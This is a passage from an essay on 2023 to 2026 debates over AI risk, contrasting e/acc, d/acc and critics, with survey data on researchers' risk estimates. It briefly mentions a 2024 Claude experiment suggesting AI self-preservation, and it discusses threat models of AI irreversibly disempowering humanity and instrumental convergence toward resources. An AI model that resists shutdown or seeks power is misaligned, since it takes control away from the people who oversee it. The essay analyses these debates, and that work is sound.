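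Even a lasting balance among many AI systems might not protect people. Growiec and Prettner think prolonged competition between powerful AIs would also be bad for human control and access to resources. In nineteenth-century America, thousands of hunters and dealers competed to sell passenger pigeons, and none of them controlled the trade. Competition made restraint harder, because another hunter was likely to catch any bird that one hunter spared, and the species was extinct by 1914.

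## Public debates over AI risk, 2023 to 2026

Most people who want faster AI argue that an unconscious machine won't kill everyone and spread through the galaxy, while their opponents think it might. Supporters of faster AI rarely argue in public that this outcome would be fine. Two people can therefore agree about which futures are good and still take opposite sides, because they disagree about what AI will do or whom to trust with it.

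### Andreessen and Verdon in 2023

In October 2023 Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the investment firm a16z, published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto". He names Beff Jezos, bayeslord and Nick Land among his "patron saints" and takes from Land the idea of a techno-capital machine, but he leaves out their arguments from physics. He wants the whole world to use as much energy as rich countries do, and then a thousand times more, so that more people could live and everyone could live better. He thinks the Earth could easily support 50 billion people, with many more on other planets. A longtermist who accepts the total view could agree with nearly all of this.

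Andreessen's case for speeding up AI also rests on welfare. He expects AI to save lives, so he thinks slowing it down will lead to deaths, and he calls deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". This assumes that AI won't kill large numbers of people itself. In an essay that June, he had argued that a machine is not alive and never evolved to fight for survival, so it will no more decide to kill us than a toaster will. The 2024 experiment with Claude suggests that he may be wrong about that, in which case his own concern for avoidable deaths is a reason for caution.

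When Verdon appeared on the Lex Fridman Podcast that December, Fridman introduced e/acc's supporters as people who see AI as a great social equaliser. Verdon trusted customers to insist on safe products and worried more about governments and a few large companies controlling AI. AI can be an equaliser only if ordinary people can use systems roughly as good as those that powerful people keep for themselves. Their access depends on prices, laws and what companies choose to release.

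### Buterin's selective optimism

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replied to Andreessen in November with *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023). He shares the hope of a far brighter future but thinks the direction of technology matters as well as its speed. He says opponents of technology see safety behind us and dystopia ahead, while accelerationists see danger behind us and utopia ahead. Buterin sees danger behind us and several paths ahead, some good and some bad, and he doubts that profit-seeking companies will find the good ones without help.

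Buterin called his alternative d/acc. The "d" stands mainly for "defensive", but also for "decentralised", "democratic" and "differential". Its supporters want to speed up technologies that aid defence more than attack and that spread power instead of concentrating it. In a follow-up essay, Buterin (2025) lists signs of progress such as open-source vaccines, cleaner indoor air and Community Notes, which lets users of X add corrections to misleading posts. He says the defence he has in mind is more like democratic Switzerland than a medieval lord's castle, which protects people but also helps the lord rule them.

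Buterin told 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation that runs a podcast, that he expects defence to make societies freer. He argued that island powers that trade by sea are more likely to value freedom and democracy, whereas people on the Mongolian steppe had to conquer or be conquered. The mechanism is plausible, because people who can defend themselves easily have less need of a strong ruler, but the history is rough. Japan is a group of islands, and its rulers shut out most foreigners for two centuries. Sorting technologies into defensive and offensive ones is harder, because an AI that finds flaws in software helps both the engineers who repair them and the criminals who exploit them.

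Buterin judges the future by human agency as well as total welfare, and not by energy. In 2023 he worried that even a friendly superintelligence would leave humans as little more than its pets. They might be blissfully happy, and the superintelligence might capture all the Sun's light, but humans would no longer decide anything important. He was still concerned about human agency in May 2026. *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026) discusses "sanctuary technology", which keeps people safe and helps them coordinate without taking away their freedom.

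He has put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 10 per cent. In his 2025 essay he suggested that governments prepare a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two, in case they need time at a critical moment. Few people who share his distrust of governments would go that far. He does because, despite his optimism about other technologies, he thinks AI could irreversibly disempower humanity.

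### Verdon against Leahy

Verdon and Leahy debated for nearly three hours in early 2024. Their topics included the false vacuum, whether anyone should ban a technology, whether growth is the same as value, and whether it would be acceptable to publish the designs of an F-16 fighter.

Leaded petrol, another of their examples, is hard to reconcile with the belief that markets make products safe. American refiners sold it for about fifty years before regulators began to phase it out. Drivers got smoother engines, but children who had no part in the sale breathed the lead. The example also gives Verdon's side some support, because the harm might have taken even longer to discover if one authority had controlled all the research. Companies that made the additive paid for much of the early research on its safety, and the geochemist Clair Patterson, who showed how far the lead had spread, worked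 independently of them.

Someone who downloads the fighter's designs still needs a factory, rare materials and a trained pilot, whereas someone who downloads a powerful AI model needs only computers to run it and can copy it at almost no cost. Releasing such a model openly may make everyone safer if defenders can use it to repair weaknesses faster than attackers find them. It may not if one successful attack can do damage that nobody can repair, as with an engineered virus. Whether these conditions hold is a factual question, and someone who cared only about energy would need to answer it, as would someone who cared only about welfare.

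### Whether anyone can steer

Buterin and Verdon debated each other in 2026. a16z crypto released the recording on 25 March as *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026), and Andreessen's firm reposted it on 9 April as *Who Controls AI Acceleration?*. The discussion of thermodynamics, entropy and civilisation begins seven minutes in and lasts about 21 minutes, while the chapter on the core disagreement lasts only four. Most of the remaining hour or so covers open source, whether to slow AI down, autonomous agents, and whether cryptocurrency technology could help humans and AI systems trust one another.

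According to a16z crypto, the central question was whether acceleration can be steered. Buterin had written in 2023 that people have to choose the directions they want. Verdon's answer is less consistent. In July he told Manifold that progress is inevitable, that climbing the Kardashev scale is "our destiny", and that nobody has the power to stop it. Later in the interview he said the world is far more steerable than people think. He credited e/acc with preventing excessive regulation of AI ("we won, right? At least for now") and thought things would have gone badly if nobody had tried.

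These statements are compatible if progress is certain over centuries but a government could block it for decades. But in that case, thermodynamics has little bearing on whether a legislature should pass a particular law next year.

Buterin and Verdon both fear that one company or country will gain far more capable AI than everyone else. Buterin explained to 80,000 Hours that the danger depends on how AI grows. If every system grows exponentially at the same rate, the ratios between them stay the same, so a developer with a 10 per cent lead keeps a 10 per cent lead. If growth is faster than exponential, the lead widens. For example, suppose that doubling a system's capability quadruples the speed at which it improves:

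d*x*/d*t* = *x*²

If the leader starts at 1.1 and the follower at 1, the leader reaches 110 by the time the follower reaches 10. In the worst case Buterin describes, someone makes a sudden leap, such as finding an algorithm equivalent to a hundredfold increase in computing power, and uses it to find the next improvements before anyone else can.

Verdon thinks people who predicted an overnight explosion ignored the thermodynamic limits of computing, and he expects progress to slow for a while because we can build only so many power stations. This is a proper use of physics in the debate, since energy does constrain computers. But Extropic aims to loosen that constraint, and Verdon hopes to get 10,000 times more intelligence from each watt. If he succeeds, a shortage of power stations will do much less to stop a leader from pulling away.

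His remedy is to spread AI widely, so that everyone has a personal AI under their own control. He wants the American constitution to protect freedom of "synthetic speech" and a right to own AI hardware, as it already protects speech and weapons. Widespread personal AI would limit the power of governments and large companies if AI grows at a steady exponential rate. If small leads widen quickly, a personal AI might soon be nearly useless against the leading system.

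### What Verdon has changed since 2022

Verdon has become more open to central authority since he wrote the manifesto. He told Manifold that he used to favour pure decentralisation but now thinks some balance is important. He argues that because little information reaches the people at the top, they should exert only a little control. His example is the Federal Reserve, which sets an interest rate and leaves the rest to companies. He could accept something as simple for AI one day, but he has seen no proposal of the right scope. Until we understand the technology better, he thinks it best to have no regulation.

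He has also changed what he wants to maximise. He still measures progress on the Kardashev scale, but he told his interviewers that the "ultimate good" is a civilisation's total intelligence, which is its power multiplied by the intelligence it gets from each watt. A civilisation that got 10,000 times more intelligence per watt could use a hundredth of today's energy and still be a hundred times as intelligent. That would be a great success by his new standard, even though the civilisation would have moved down the Kardashev scale.

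Verdon has added the neuroscientist Karl Friston to his sources. Friston holds that living things persist by predicting their surroundings and avoiding surprises, which they do by minimising a quantity he calls free energy. This is a statistical measure of how badly a model fits what an organism senses, whereas the free energy Verdon wants us to capture as much of as possible is energy that can do work. The two may be connected, since an animal that predicts well should find more food, but an animal can also avoid surprises by staying in its burrow, where it finds little food.

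Verdon regards pleasure and pain as noisy estimates of our chances of surviving or passing something on, so he would rather maximise persistence directly. Treating pain as an estimate is a reasonable account of why it evolved. But nurses give dying patients morphine because the pain is bad for them, even in their last days, when it no longer warns of anything they could avoid.

When Hsu asked for a nightmare scenario, Verdon described a world government that controls the only powerful AI, manipulates its citizens and crushes dissent. He said he would "rather die" than let it happen. He objects partly that such a government would stifle progress, which is consistent with judging outcomes by energy. But he also called it "no way to live". If the dictatorship could build collectors around the Sun sooner than any free society, it would be the better choice by the measure of energy, yet Verdon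 seems unlikely to support it.

### Politics, temperament and tactics

Hsu calls the argument a clash of "political priors" and cannot recall meeting anyone who fears AI and is also a strict free-market libertarian. Some people come close. Buterin fears both governments and AI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz campaigns against American restrictions on shipping and wants less regulation of housing and medicine, but he supports strict rules for advanced AI. They show that people can distrust governments and still worry about AI, although such distrust may make the worry less common.

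On Manifold, Hsu laid out an argument that stopping AI might require tyranny. On this argument, if one country, such as Singapore, kept building AI, it would win, so only a world government could control AI, and whoever ran that government could control everyone. The first step is questionable because Singapore could not build a leading system without advanced chips, and only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the machines that print them. A few governments might limit AI by treaty, as they have limited nuclear weapons while remaining independent.

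Verdon detests the comparison of AI to nuclear weapons, because nuclear weapons only destroy, whereas AI is useful. He therefore expects that China and the United States would both cheat on a pause. He may be right, since North Korea built a bomb despite having joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. His fear of tyranny would also be more realistic if people could build dangerous AI on ordinary computers, because governments would then have to watch what people did at home.

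Verdon and Hsu also disagree with their opponents about caution. Verdon accused "doomers" of trying to eliminate variance because they can't tolerate uncertainty, and compared them to someone made anxious by a water bottle at the edge of a table. Hsu suggested that doomers would accept as much variance as possible if the chance of disaster for humans stayed very low. Verdon answered that nobody can make that trade, because neither the extreme events people fear nor world-changing inventions can be predicted. He added that investors who stay out of the market keep their money safe but never grow rich.

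Investors do make that trade, however, by spreading their money so that no single loss ruins them. Suppose a bet doubles your stake nine times out of ten and otherwise loses all of it. If you stake everything once a year for twenty years, your wealth grows more than 100,000-fold on average, but you have an 88 per cent chance of ending up with nothing. A careful investor stakes only part of her savings each time. Humanity could similarly take chances freely with medicines and power stations, while being much more careful with anything that might kill everyone.

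Verdon's account of how e/acc began suggests that its opposition to pessimism came before its philosophy. In AlphaGrowth's *e/acc explained by @BasedBeffJezos*, the transcript of an online discussion, he recalls that the founders knew they had to fight a pessimistic mood before they could define it. They decided to engineer a "viral sort of culture of optimism". He also told Manifold that he had deliberately taken the position furthest from the prevailing one because algorithms reward extremes, regardless of where his own opinions lay between safety and unrestrained acceleration. He thought of Beff Jezos as a character who could win public attention and so influence policy.

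Verdon may still sincerely believe the physics. He studied black holes and information before he worked on quantum computers, and he left a secure career to build chips that he thinks will raise civilisation's energy use and intelligence. But when someone chooses a position partly for its effect on an audience, his holding it is weaker evidence that it follows from his theory. Verdon also admits he is biased, because he sells an alternative to the chips AI companies use now.

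### People who break the pattern

Some people favour rapid AI development because they care about welfare. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, formerly of the AI forecasting group Epoch and co-founders of the company Mechanize, think AI could bring explosive economic growth and abundance. They consider the evidence for catastrophe weak compared with what people would lose by waiting. Bostrom's 2026 paper on timing also gives a welfarist reason for haste, assuming that only people now alive count.

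Some longtermists oppose a pause. Carl Shulman, who compared how much pleasure and pain a joule could produce, said in a 2024 interview that he did not support an enforced pause on AI research at that time. He thought a pause would achieve more later, when researchers had more capable systems to study, and that campaigning for one too early could waste political support. He takes the danger very seriously, so his disagreement with those who want to stop now is mostly about what a pause would accomplish.

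Conversely, many people who want to halt the most advanced AI are not longtermists. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, released a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, who advised Barack Obama on national security, both signed it, though they are unlikely to share a theory of population ethics.

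Elon Musk fits neither camp. In 2022 he called MacAskill's book on longtermism a close match for his philosophy. In 2023 he signed a letter asking AI companies to pause for six months, and he has put the chance that AI goes catastrophically wrong at 10 to 20 per cent. In 2026 Verdon told Manifold that Musk had gone "fully all in" on e/acc when he pitched SpaceX as a builder of AI satellites around the Sun. Musk's business has changed considerably over this period, but he still has much the same hope of spreading consciousness beyond Earth.

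People who share a fear can also recommend different remedies. On 1 December 2026, EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* reported Buterin's objections to Plan C, a strategy in which safety-minded laboratories would get ahead of less trusted rivals and then push for a worldwide halt. Buterin thinks the race could make even those laboratories distrust one another. He would prefer to strengthen defences widely and give more people access to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

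Values matter more when people agree that machines may replace us. Hsu said that if "some ape-like thing" is still in charge in the far future, something will have gone very badly wrong. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in 2023 that we should prepare for AI to succeed us rather than resist it. Someone could accept all their forecasts and still be horrified by the prospect. No experiment on an AI system would settle that disagreement, although evidence about whether the successors were conscious could change some people's minds.

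### One ideology or two

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres think that outsiders make too much of the quarrel between accelerationists and doomers. In a 2024 paper they group longtermism with transhumanism, effective altruism and four other movements under the acronym TESCREAL. They argue that these movements share members and funders, descend partly from twentieth-century eugenics, and promise a utopia of enhanced or digital people in space. Torres regards e/acc as a variant of the same ideology. On this view, the two sides are arguing about how to reach a future that most of humanity never chose, and they distract attention from the people whom AI harms today. Gebru and Torres would prefer developers to build systems for specific purposes, which engineers can define and test.

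There is evidence that the two camps overlap. Extropic's name recalls the Extropians, a transhumanist movement that began in the 1980s. In his essay about optimism, Buterin thanks Nate Soares for comments. Soares runs an institute that wants to stop the race to superintelligence. Verdon recorded his Manifold interview in Berkeley, at a meeting place of the community he was criticising. Both camps also talk about filling the galaxy with minds that need not be biological.

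James Hughes, a sociologist and transhumanist, and Eli Sennesh replied to an earlier version of the criticism in 2023. They objected that the acronym lumps together people with opposed politics, including socialists who want everyone to benefit from new technology. Shared ancestry also doesn't tell us whether a claim is true. A eugenicist's support for longer lives would not make it wrong to cure cancer, and the quality of an estimate of AI risk doesn't depend on who makes it. The accounts also differ in substance, since they imply different judgments about the unconscious galaxy.

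If Gebru and Torres are right that both camps want essentially the same future, then something else, such as their forecasts, politics or interests, must explain why one camp wants to speed up and the other wants to slow down.

### What surveys can tell us

A survey could test this directly, but nobody appears to have published one that asks AI researchers or the public whether they value energy, welfare or additional future lives and compares their answers with their estimates of AI risk.

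The closest available evidence suggests that factual questions matter a great deal in disputes about AI risk. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the group AI Impacts, the median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The researchers were split over whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity, but AI Impacts did not ask them about population ethics. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for a 2025 paper and found that they tended to see AI either as a tool we can control or as an agent we may not be able to control. Only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the usual name for Omohundro's point about self-preservation and resources, and those least worried about catastrophe tended to know least about such ideas. Worried people are also more likely to read about these ideas, so the finding does not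 show that learning about them causes worry.

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics discuss their disagreement for eight weeks. By the end, the median worried participant still gave a 20 per cent chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, compared with 0.12 per cent for the median sceptic. When the organisers asked about a wider range of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, including a large fall in human well-being, the medians were much closer, at 40 and 30 per cent. The sceptics disagreed mainly about how soon AI would become powerful enough to cause such outcomes, and how easily people could respond in the meantime. The study had only 22 participants, none of them chosen to represent e/acc, so we can't use it to estimate how common this kind of disagreement is among accelerationists. But it shows that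 people can differ more than a hundredfold about the danger this century without disagreeing about what would count as a disaster.
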